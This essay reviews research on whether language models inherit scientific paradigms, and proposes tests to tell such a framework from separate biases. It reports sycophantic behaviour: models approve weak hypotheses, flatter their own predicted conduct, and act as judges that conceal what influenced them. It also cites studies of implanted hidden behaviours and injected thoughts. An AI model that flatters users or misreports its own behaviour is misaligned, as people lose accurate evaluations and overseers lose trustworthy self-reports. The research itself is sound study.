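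A model had already overturned a belief in pure mathematics that July. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, any set of polynomial formulas that met a simple condition could be reversed by another set of polynomials. Any mathematician can check the counterexample by hand, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

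OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also from October 2026, bears on the argument about new axioms in another way. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Complexity theorists had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, so the model did not reject a settled belief. But according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A sceptic could reply that every construction combines existing concepts, but the same is true of Einstein's use of Riemann's geometry to describe gravity.

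These results can support two conclusions about inherited paradigms. One is that a model can overturn what a field believes. The Anthropic model had presumably learned from many papers that treated the 3SUM hypothesis as a safe assumption, yet it found a method that the hypothesis ruled out. This suggests that training on a consensus does not always prevent a model from contradicting it.

The models refuted these hypotheses by the field's own standard of proof, so nobody had to accept a new kind of evidence. Computer scientists had also labelled them as hypotheses and stated which results depended on them, unlike the hidden assumptions Kuhn described. Copernicus's opponents had no such proof to check, because they disagreed with him about what a theory of motion had to explain. The refutations therefore show that a model can reject a widely held belief within a framework, but not that it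 can reject the framework itself.

A model may also learn to depart from consensus more easily in mathematics than in most fields. Training on computer-checked problems rewards a correct answer even if every textbook disagrees. No such check exists for most questions in economics or medicine, where much of the reward comes from people or sources that share the field's assumptions.

Even in technical fields, a model may accept the consensus until someone urges it to question it. Willison (2026) quotes the prompts that Anthropic researchers gave Claude Mythos while they looked for flaws in cryptographic methods. In one prompt, they complain that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". With more encouragement, the model found flaws in the HAWK digital signature scheme and in a weakened version of the AES encryption standard. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests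 that a model may follow a field's belief by default even when it is able to overturn it.

### Do models say no to weak ideas?

Researchers rarely have a condition that rules out the accepted answer, or a colleague who insists it is wrong. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what models do without such help in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They had 26 models propose hypotheses about research puzzles taken from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The preprints' authors rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to pursue them. More than 5,000 scientists supplied usable ratings.

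The models rarely predicted that an expected effect would be absent. The human authors predicted this in only 0.8% of the papers, but every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors predicted no effect, none of the models did. The reasoning models' hypotheses were about as diverse as the authors' own, so a general lack of variety doesn't seem to explain the gap. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the authors could draw on preliminary results that the models never saw. But the gap remained when the researchers gave the models more of each paper or let them search the web.

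Models also seldom rejected ideas as judges. Scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores, while the LLM judges placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The models' scores correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35 on any measure, and telling the models to use the extremes of the scale barely helped. They also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than human-written ones. On a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the human ones 4.36.

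Bao and colleagues call this pattern a kind of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to please their users. If post-training for agreeableness were the main cause of the missing "no effect" predictions, models from before that training should make more of them, but they did not do so consistently. Another possible cause is the scientific literature. Researchers often leave negative results unpublished, so a model trained on published papers would learn that expected effects usually turn up. It would have inherited a publishing habit common to many fields, which is broader than a stereotype but is not any one field's theory or standard of evidence.

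The lenient judging looks more like a general tendency to approve than a bias toward one framework. A judge biased toward a framework would mark down ideas that conflict with it, but these judges approved of almost everything. The general-purpose models that graded research ideas for Gong and colleagues were also often lenient. Training can reduce the problem. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' preferences, and it picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time, while the general-purpose judges they scored the same way did little better than chance.

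But a model that learns from scientists which hypotheses to reject may also learn their loyalties to particular ideas. The scientists in the study were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and they cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. Bao and colleagues did not sort the hypotheses by school of thought, so their results cannot show whether the trained model rejects weak ideas or unfamiliar ones.

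## Can a model be asked what it takes for granted?

Asking a model directly what it assumes would take much less work than preparing anomalies or invented worlds. The LessWrong contributor who suggested that models inherit paradigms also sketched a protocol for doing this, called Conventional Paradigm Testing. A tester can apply it to a model's answer, a research paper or a whole method of evaluation.

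The protocol starts with seven questions. The table applies them to an invented exchange in which a user asks about low mood and a model replies, "If it has lasted more than two weeks, see a doctor. Talking therapy and antidepressants both work, and exercise can help." The self-critique in the right-hand column is also invented.

| Question | Model's reply about its own advice |
|---|---|
| What does the advice assume is real? | An illness, depression, that exists in the individual |
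| What counts as knowledge? | Clinical trials and doctors' diagnoses |
| What defines success? | Fewer symptoms |
| What becomes invisible? | Debt, loneliness or bad housing as things to change |
| Who or what shapes the advice? | Medical bodies, and companies that sell treatments |
| How is the evaluator implicated? | A model trained mostly on English text may treat one culture's medicine as universal |
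| What are the limits? | The advice may not suit grief, or places with no therapists |

The tester then fills in a second table, which links each claim to its evidence, the paradigm it implies and what it excludes. For the claim that therapy and antidepressants work, the evidence might be clinical trials, and the implied paradigm might be that distress is an illness whose severity doctors can score. The last column might list remedies outside medicine, such as help with debts.

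A model could write an equally fluent and perceptive-sounding critique of the opposite advice. If the answer had attributed the problem to low pay and recommended joining a union, the critique could be that it assumes social causes, ignores biology and serves the interests of activists. The questions presuppose that an answer has hidden assumptions, so a cooperative model will report some in any answer. A tester could measure how often this happens by including answers written to avoid a particular assumption and counting the times the model reports it anyway.

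Criticism of paradigms is also common in the training text. Critics of psychiatry have argued for decades that it treats ordinary distress as illness, so a model that makes this point may only be reproducing a familiar kind of essay. That would show that the model can use the critical framework, but not that it has discovered its own default. The contributor anticipates much of this by treating every answer to the questions as specification gaming, in which a model meets a test's literal requirements without serving its purpose.

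### Can a model report on itself?

The contributor also suggests asking a model to apply the questions to its own process during a conversation. This could reveal more than a critique of the written answer would, but only if the model can detect something about itself that an outside reader can't.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice their own internal states. Lindsey took the pattern of internal activity associated with a word such as "bread", added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey warns that other details in the model's reports may be made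 up, because training text gives models "a playbook for acting like introspective agents".

Post-training strongly affects these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections. When the researchers suppressed its learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Before post-training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

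Detecting an injection may also require less self-knowledge than it seems to. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its internal activity was unaltered. Llama 3.1 70B often reported these as injections. It still performed near chance when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, so it may simply notice that something is unusual. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour, but the model reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than matched controls would explain.

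Even reliable detection of injected words would be little evidence that a model can report its paradigms, because a default framework is a pattern across many answers rather than a momentary state like an injected word. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studied such patterns by measuring how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, including one of how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. The researchers then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations, and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

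| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |

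The models seem to have learned a general theory of how AI assistants behave and applied it to themselves. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Models working from a description predicted rates of harmful behaviours 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest commercial models did not do detectably better.

Other experiments suggest that models have some self-knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites research in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. But when Blandfort and Pawar tried such training, the improvement was mostly limited to the kind of behaviour in the training examples, and the training also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict.

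Learning new habits can make a model worse at listing them. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to avoid certain ingredients. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for explicitly reporting the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model could still report on its habits in other ways, so it failed specifically at listing them on request. Conventional Paradigm Testing requires models to do something similar.

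Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, had more success with a small add-on trained to make a fine-tuned model describe its hidden behaviour. It detected all seven behaviours they had implanted, though it sometimes reported behaviours that weren't there. The method also needs the data that produced the behaviour. A tester can supply a fine-tuning set, but an assumption acquired in pretraining could come from anywhere in a vast collection of text.

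### Do questionnaires give steadier answers?

A tester could replace the open questions with a fixed questionnaire, which makes answers easier to count. But early research on political opinions shows that a model's answers can change with the wording of the question. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tried ten wordings of the question that introduces each statement, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "thoughts". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the statements, and a Mistral model to 14.

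The researchers then had the two models write opinion pieces and similar texts instead of choosing an option. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither switched the other way on any statement, which suggests that the format encouraged agreement or disagreement whatever the subject.

Both models still scored as left-wing and libertarian under every rewording of the multiple-choice test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. A model's overall lean can therefore be steadier than its individual answers. But a test for a paradigm depends on those answers, because it has to show how they fit together.

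A recent survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues comes closer to the subject of paradigms. Besides the questionnaire about whether the world is good, they asked eight models 42 questions about matters such as knowledge, human nature and what exists. The models agreed on about half of the 119 possible positions, and each model's answers were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the survey. But telling the models "You are a tax accountant" moved them towards a hierarchical view of authority, and a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the positions, including views on whether truth is relative. A model that answers consistently under one prompt can therefore change its answer under another.

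Another approach is to give the model ordinary work and look for its assumptions in the result. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combines 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. When the issues were worded neutrally, each of the eight models tested had a majority stance, meaning one it took in most of its responses, on more than 70% of them. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues, though on 69 of those it was neutral or ambivalent. The models were also very similar, with an average difference between any two of at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

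These models date from 2024, but the method is still useful because it reveals a default without asking the model to describe itself. IssueBench measures only the stance each essay takes, so it would miss an assumption that opposing essays share. For example, one essay might support cutting carbon emissions and another oppose it, while both assume that costs and benefits in money should settle the question. Someone would have to label the reasoning in each essay to find that assumption.

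### Who should label the assumptions?

Labelling thousands of essays by hand is expensive, so researchers usually use an LLM judge. IssueBench used Llama 3.1 70B, which was also one of the models under test. Röttger and colleagues compared its labels with human labels for 500 answers, and it almost never labelled support as opposition.

An assumption is harder to catch when the judge shares it. A judge trained on the same medical text as the model in the low-mood example might decide that the advice uses no particular framework. If the people who check the judge also think of depression only as an illness, they will agree with it, and the check will appear to confirm the label. Asking the judge for its reasons may not help. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that information about an author's age systematically influenced LLM judges, but they almost never mentioned it in their explanations.

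Adding more judges helps less than it might seem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, measured against the majority of 100 people. Kohli estimates that human panels of about the same size would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

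These errors concern short statements, and judges could do better or worse at labelling frameworks. If all the judges had inherited the same assumption, their errors on answers containing it would be almost perfectly correlated, and the panel would be little better than a single judge on the cases that matter most.

Human experts from rival schools are the best remedy, because each school has a reason to notice what the other takes for granted. They are also the most expensive: two experts from each of two schools, spending five minutes on each of 500 answers, would need about 167 hours in total. They may still miss what both schools accept, such as economists' shared standards of evidence, so the panel might also need a historian or a critic from another field. Telling an LLM judge to act as an expert is a poor substitute. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*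 (2024) found that this instruction only sometimes brought the judge's judgments closer to those of real experts in dietetics and mental health.

Blind coding, in which labellers don't know which model wrote an answer or what result the tester expects, costs much less. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ten LLM judges stopped favouring their own work when they couldn't tell whose it was. The judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false. But blind coding can't remove an assumption that all the labellers share. The source of an answer written in the prose of 1930 is also hard to hide, and rewriting the answer in modern prose could remove the old framework along with the style.

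One easy way to get a judge with different training is to use another company's model. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used a Claude judge to score other companies' models and then repeated the scoring with GLM-4.7. The two judges ranked the models consistently. The researchers also hid the countries' names in one check and had two people assess 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores.

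It is unclear how much a judge from a different company adds. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A tester could go further and fine-tune a judge on a rival school's literature. This would require suitable texts, and also further checks, because such training can shift unrelated judgements, as it did when Graham and colleagues trained models on partisan economics. As a practical compromise, rival experts could label a small sample to show which assumptions the LLM judges miss, and the judges could then label only the others.

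### Using self-criticism to find candidates

A model's self-criticism can be useful even when it is unreliable, if the tester checks it another way. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated version of this. A language model suggests features of a prompt that might influence the tested model's decisions, and a program varies each feature to see whether the decisions change. The program keeps the features that affect decisions but don't appear in the tested model's stated reasoning. Across seven models and three kinds of decision, it found known gender and race biases in hiring and less familiar ones, such as one related to Spanish fluency.

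Those are individual biases, but a tester could treat the output of Conventional Paradigm Testing in the same way. The invented critique suggested that the model treats low mood as an illness in the individual. To check this, the tester could write pairs of messages that are identical except that one mentions unpaid rent, and see whether the advice changes. The tester could also ask what AI assistants in general would assume, since Blandfort and Pawar found that this produces less flattering answers that are at least as accurate. Experts from rival schools could add assumptions that no model suggests.

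Even a correct suggestion about what a model assumes needs the right prompts to confirm it. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), researchers tried to detect an assumption about users' gender that had been deliberately trained into a Gemma model. They did not find it by comparing how the altered and original models answered ordinary prompts. Even on 57 prompts chosen as likely to reveal it, the altered model made gender assumptions less than 7% of the time, not significantly more often than the original.

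## What test would tell an inherited paradigm from a set of separate biases?

No published study appears to have fully tested whether a language model has inherited a framework or only a set of separate biases. But researchers have published most of the parts such a test would need, and a tester could combine them. Rival experts and the models' self-criticism can supply candidate assumptions. The tester must then check whether those assumptions behave as a unit.

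### What each hypothesis predicts

The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If the model inherited a framework | If it has separate biases |
|---|---|---|
| Joint occurrence | The assumptions appear together far more often than their separate rates imply | They appear together about as often as their separate rates imply |
| Changing one assumption | The others move too | The others stay where they were |
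| Match with people's text | The links between assumptions resemble those in specialists' writing more than those in lay people's | Each bias may be as common as in some body of text, but the links match neither |
| A dated change in the field | Models trained on later text differ in several connected assumptions, even on cases the change did not mention | Each assumption changes by itself and at its own pace |
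| Anomalies | The model protects central assumptions and adjusts minor ones, as the field's members would | The model's reaction varies from case to case |

The comparison with people's text has to include the links between beliefs, because two groups can hold the same beliefs equally often and still connect them differently. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, developed a way to compare such links inside a model. They told eight models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and measured how closely 33 pairs of opposites, such as soft and hard or good and bad, lined up in the model's internal activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, "hard" lined up with "good" for the conservative persona but not for the liberal one. They then trained simple word-association models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. Across the 528 combinations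 of the 33 pairs, the differences between the two personas correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between the two bodies of text.

Their prompts named the political side, so the result shows that models can express both outlooks, but not which one they use by default. A tester could make the same comparison with a model's default answers about low mood, using psychiatric journals and online discussions as the two bodies of text. If the links between assumptions matched the online discussions better, the model would have inherited common sense rather than a field's paradigm. The comparison needs a long list of assumptions, because 5 assumptions form only 10 pairs, while 20 form 190.

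For the dated-change test, the tester needs a change as well documented as the one in the kidney equation, and separate models trained on text from before and after it, with reliable training cutoffs. For the anomaly test, the tester needs results that the model cannot recognise from its training text. The longer protocol in *the idea of paradigm testing of llms*, the LessWrong post behind the inheritance claim, has a column for how a text handles anomalies, but gives no rule for interpreting it. Kuhn's account suggests one. The tester could check whether the model demands more evidence for an anomaly that conflicts with a central assumption than for an equally well-supported anomaly that conflicts with a minor one.

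### Counting assumptions that appear together

An invented example illustrates why separate bias scores cannot decide between the hypotheses. Suppose a model gives 200 answers to people who describe low mood, and labellers check each answer for five assumptions:

- lasting low mood is an illness in the individual;
- clinical trials are the best evidence of what helps;
- success means fewer symptoms;
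- professionals should lead the response;
- debt or bad housing is background, not something to change.

Each assumption appears in 80% of the answers. If the five are independent, the share of answers that contain all of them is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about 66 of the 200. If one framework governs all five, they can appear together in up to 80% of the answers, or 160.

| Answers containing | Five independent biases | One framework |
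|---|---|---|
| All five assumptions | 66 | 160 |
| One to four | 134 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 40 |

A tester who scored each bias separately would record 80% for all five in both cases. The scores would be the same even if no answer contained all five, since each answer could leave out exactly one assumption, with each assumption missing from 40 of the 200 answers. If the biases were independent, the chance that an answer contained none of the five would be 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, so even a few such answers would suggest that the model has a second way of answering.

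### Why else might assumptions go together?

A real count would probably fall between 66 and 160, and a high count could have causes other than a framework. Some assumptions are logically connected. Anyone who calls low mood an illness will tend to measure recovery by symptoms, because that is much of what "illness" means. The most informative pairs are those where a person could accept one assumption and reject the other without contradiction. For example, someone could deny that low mood is an illness and still want clinical trials, perhaps of debt relief. Restricting the test to such pairs may leave out part of what holds a paradigm together, because Kuhn thought that the meanings of its terms help to do so.

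Prose style can also link assumptions. A model writing in the style of a medical leaflet will mention symptoms, trials and doctors, even if it would leave them out in another style.

A model also tends to keep an answer consistent with its opening, because each token depends on the ones before it. Asking about each assumption in a new conversation removes this effect, but it also removes the correlation between answers that would suggest a shared paradigm. When the model and prompts stay the same, separate conversations are independent draws, so whether the model calls low mood an illness in one doesn't help predict what it writes about trials in another.

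Pooling answers to different prompts creates false links between assumptions. Suppose 100 of the 200 answers are to prompts asking for a doctor's advice, and each assumption appears in 95% of them. The other 100 are to prompts asking for a friend's advice, and each assumption appears in 65%. The overall rates are still 80%, and the assumptions are independent within each group. Yet all five appear together in about 77 answers from the first group and 12 from the second, a total of 89 instead of the 66 expected from the overall rates. The tester should therefore calculate the expected number for each prompt separately and add up the results. Pooling answers from different models causes the same problem.

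The calculation can't distinguish a framework from independent biases when a model almost always makes the assumptions. If each one appeared in 99% of the answers, independent biases would produce all five in about 190 of the 200, and a framework would produce them in 198. At 100% there would be no difference. This is a problem because a model that had completely absorbed a framework would make all five assumptions in every answer.

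### What has factor analysis found in language models?

Factor analysis extends this counting to longer lists of assumptions. It explains the correlations between many answers by a few hidden variables, called factors. In the simplest version, the answer to item *j* is

*xⱼ* = *λⱼf* + *eⱼ*,

where *f* is the hidden factor, *λⱼ* is the item's loading (how strongly it depends on the factor), and *eⱼ* is whatever is peculiar to that item. If the variables have a standard scale, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. Two items with loadings of 0.8 correlate at 0.64, and items with no common factor do not correlate at all.

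A tester can write down several possible structures in advance and see which fits the data best. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes such a comparison of six structures for the abilities underlying AI benchmark scores. For the low-mood example, the candidates could be five unrelated biases, one framework, one factor for prose style, and a framework plus a style factor.

Researchers who apply factor analysis to models often find one large factor, but it may not be the one they were looking for. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variation in their scores. This component partly reflected how readily a model claimed feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers were. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded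 Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmark scores across 156 models. Stronger models tend to do better on every benchmark, so scores can correlate even when the tasks have little in common.

A habit of agreeing can produce a large factor too. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated such habits from real traits by using pairs of opposed statements. In a personality test, someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who agrees with everything will accept both. Across many respondents, the covariance between average answers to the two kinds of statement is

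*σ*²(bias) − *σ*²(trait),

so the correlation is negative if the trait varies more and positive if the bias does. On five personality traits it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 among 56 models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% between people. The bias was weaker in the commercial models but did not disappear.

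Researchers can easily copy this remedy by making half the items statements that the framework's supporters would accept, such as "lasting low mood is an illness", and half statements that those supporters would reject, such as "lasting low mood is usually a reasonable response to hardship".

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, report a result that seems to conflict with this. They had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires while playing real Lithuanian employees. In all 31 models that they checked repeatedly, the opposed statements correlated negatively, as they should. The results probably differ because Meyer and colleagues compared models with one another, while Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the different people that each model played.

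A factor analysis across models can show that models with more of one assumption also have more of another. But if every model has inherited the same paradigm to the same degree, they won't differ, and the analysis will find nothing. The variation then has to come from within one model, across prompts or personas, and answers from personas may be too tidy. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that 67% of the pairs of scales they could compare were too closely related to count as separate in the models' answers, against 33% in the employees' own. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that, in a different class of models, correlations between answers were close to the human level in most samples but followed one general direction instead of the questionnaire's separate scales.

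A model can therefore make a set of assumptions look more unified than it is in any human field. A close match with the human pattern can also arise by chance. On a work-engagement questionnaire, the models' factors had an average similarity of 0.86 to the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the item labels, the average was still 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than shuffled labels. A comparison of a model's assumptions with those in psychiatric journals needs the same shuffling test.

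Predicting new answers is a harder test than fitting old ones. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single hidden variable, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's responses to new prompts, and found that it usefully described highly capable models. They studied beliefs, not frameworks, but the same method would work for frameworks. A tester could use some of a model's answers to estimate how far it treats low mood as an illness, then use that estimate to predict what it will accept as evidence in other answers.

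### Does a question measure the same thing in both models?

Several of these comparisons involve two models, such as a vintage model and its modern twin. They assume measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition:

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*).

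Here *X* is the answer, *ξ* is the underlying quantity and *g* is the group. For a given value of the underlying quantity, the distribution of answers should be the same in every group.

Researchers usually check measurement invariance in steps. Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that the factor affects each item as strongly in one group as in the other. Scalar invariance also requires each item to have the same starting point (intercept) in both groups. Otherwise, a difference in average scores may not reflect a difference in the underlying quantity. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) simulated men's and women's answers with a language model and found good support for configural and metric invariance but limited support for scalar invariance.

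Comparisons between models and people have been less successful. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study in which three models answered a standard personality test. The models agreed with contradictory statements, and their answers did not form the five factors found in people's answers, even where the usual measure of reliability seemed acceptable.

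Researchers disagree about how strict the test should be. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that the human index it builds on also fails the invariance test across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the strict requirement.

In a test of paradigms, a failure of invariance may itself be a finding. When astronomers accepted that the Earth moves, "planet" came to cover different bodies. A question about planets would therefore measure different things in a model trained on Ptolemy and a model trained on modern text, because their frameworks would differ. Badly scanned training text could produce the same failure, so the tester should check whether the items that fail are the ones whose meaning historians say has changed.

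### Denying one assumption

Correlations have too many possible explanations, so the test should centre on an intervention. The tester uses the prompt to deny one assumption and measures whether the model's other assumptions change. In people, they often would. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) describes human beliefs as networks in which a shift in one can trigger changes in others.

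In the low-mood example, the tester could add "Assume that lasting low mood is not an illness" to each request and count how often the model still treats clinical trials as the best evidence. The control is a version of the request that borrows the rival school's wording, such as "distress" instead of "depression", but denies nothing. The effect of denying assumption *i* on assumption *j* is then

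Δᵢⱼ = *P*(*j* | deny *i*) − *P*(*j* | change of style only).

If the reliance on trials fell from 80% to 50% after the denial and to 77% after the change of style, the effect of the denial would be 50 − 77 = −27 percentage points. Denying each of the five assumptions in turn and measuring the other four gives 20 such effects. Nearly all of them should be close to zero if the biases are separate, but many should be large if the assumptions form a framework. The central assumptions in a framework are the ones whose denial moves the most others.

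This method still works when an assumption appears in every answer, because denying the assumption creates the variation that the answers lack. It also reduces the problem of prose style if the control is good. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) already separates wording from content in political tests by estimating the effect of a question's terminology apart from the effect of its premise.

The tester must first check that the model accepted the denial. If the model still describes low mood as an illness, there was no reason for its other assumptions to change, and the trial can't show whether they are linked. Failure to accept the denial could even be a sign of a framework, since a belief is harder to change when it is tied to others. The tester should decide beforehand how to count such cases, because otherwise any result could be taken as support for inheritance.

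A denial may also shift the other assumptions only because it suggests that the writer is a critic of psychiatry, and the model then answers as such critics usually do. Graham and colleagues suspected the same mechanism in their political experiments. A second control could test for this by giving the model a cue typical of these critics but irrelevant to the question, such as a political slogan. If the slogan shifted the assumptions as much as the denial did, the model would have learned only who believes what, not a framework.

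Prompts are also a weak way to change what a model assumes. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models given a false fact in the prompt abandoned it more readily when challenged than models trained on synthetic documents that treated it as true. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* reports that when researchers described a belief in the prompt, its specific effect on other answers almost vanished once they controlled for similarity of wording, but the effect remained when they trained the belief into the model. A negative result from prompts alone would therefore not rule out a framework.

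### Training on texts that differ only in framework

That study of first-person reactions is also the closest published template for the next part of the test. The researchers took everyday situations, such as a late bus, and had GPT-4o write a neutral reaction to each, plus one reaction for each of six beliefs about the self, including being incapable and being unlovable. Every set of reactions used the same situations and questions, so the sets differed mainly in the belief expressed.

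They trained ten models on these immediate reactions and tested them on matters the reactions rarely touched, such as how to explain an event or what to notice in it. Three explanations of what a model had learned predicted different results. If it had only learned associations between certain wordings, its other answers should change in no particular direction. If it had picked up a gloomy tone, all the negative beliefs should strengthen together, and likewise the positive beliefs for a cheerful tone. If it had acquired the belief behind the reactions, that belief should strengthen more than the others.

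The results favoured the last explanation. Among the answers with the right tone, models chose the trained belief 46–52% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split. Training on the neutral reactions did not have this effect. However, when the researchers subtracted each reply's score under a neutral opening, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 percentage points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. This weakens the result, because that model had largely learned to prefer certain replies whatever the situation, whereas a framework should affect how a model handles a particular case.

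A tester could adapt the design by having both schools explain the same several hundred cases of low mood, at the same length and level of formality. The explanations would not mention evidence, and the tester would then check whether training on them changed what the model treated as evidence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gives a reason to keep the level of formality constant. In its experiments, replacing technical language with everyday language left false facts somewhat less firmly established in the models, though consistency between documents mattered more.

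If the standards of evidence did change, the link must already have been in the model, because the training text never mentioned evidence. That would be good evidence of a connected framework, but it would not show that the model learned the link from a field's literature.

To test whether a model inherits the links between assumptions from its training text, a tester has to control those links. Suppose the tester writes 10,000 documents about an invented science with five assumptions, each of which appears in 80% of the documents. In one version, the same 8,000 documents contain all five. In the other, the tester distributes the same sentences independently, so only about 3,300 documents contain all five. The topic, the style and the frequency of each assumption are the same in both. The tester then trains a copy of the same model on each version. If the copies differ in how often they combine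 the assumptions, even when each question comes in a separate prompt about a different case, they have inherited links as well as frequencies. If they combine the assumptions equally often, logic or a habit the model already had better explains why they do so.

Testing with an invented science avoids interference from what the model has already learned, but it cannot show what real models inherited. To study those, a tester can compare a model before and after post-training. A framework that came from the literature should already be present in the pretrained version, while one that appears only later probably came from raters or example answers. Pretrained models often continue a question instead of answering it, so both versions should be given the same unfinished documents to complete.

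Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, made this kind of comparison for political opinions. They classified samples of the text used to train three open models and found 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in every training set. Across eight policy issues, the text's stance correlated with the models' stance at 0.88. Most of the pretrained models already showed the pattern, and it persisted through post-training.

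This is useful evidence that opinions follow the text, but separate biases would produce the same correlation, because the researchers scored each issue by itself. The training sets also had very similar stances, so the study cannot show that a model trained on different text would have different opinions. A tester could improve on the study by comparing the links between issues, and could further separate the two stages of training by swapping post-training data between models, as Itzhak and colleagues did.

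### Running the test

The field should have two active schools of thought, so that the training text contains both and experts from each can check the questions. Members of each school would write half the questions and record which answer each framework leads to. The tester would keep a question only if both schools agreed on how the frameworks' answers differ. This will eliminate most candidates, because only about one in ten of the economics findings that Lee and colleagues searched were contested.

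Labellers should record an answer's frame separately from its stance, without knowing which prompt produced the answer. If an LLM does the labelling, experts from both schools should check a sample of its labels.

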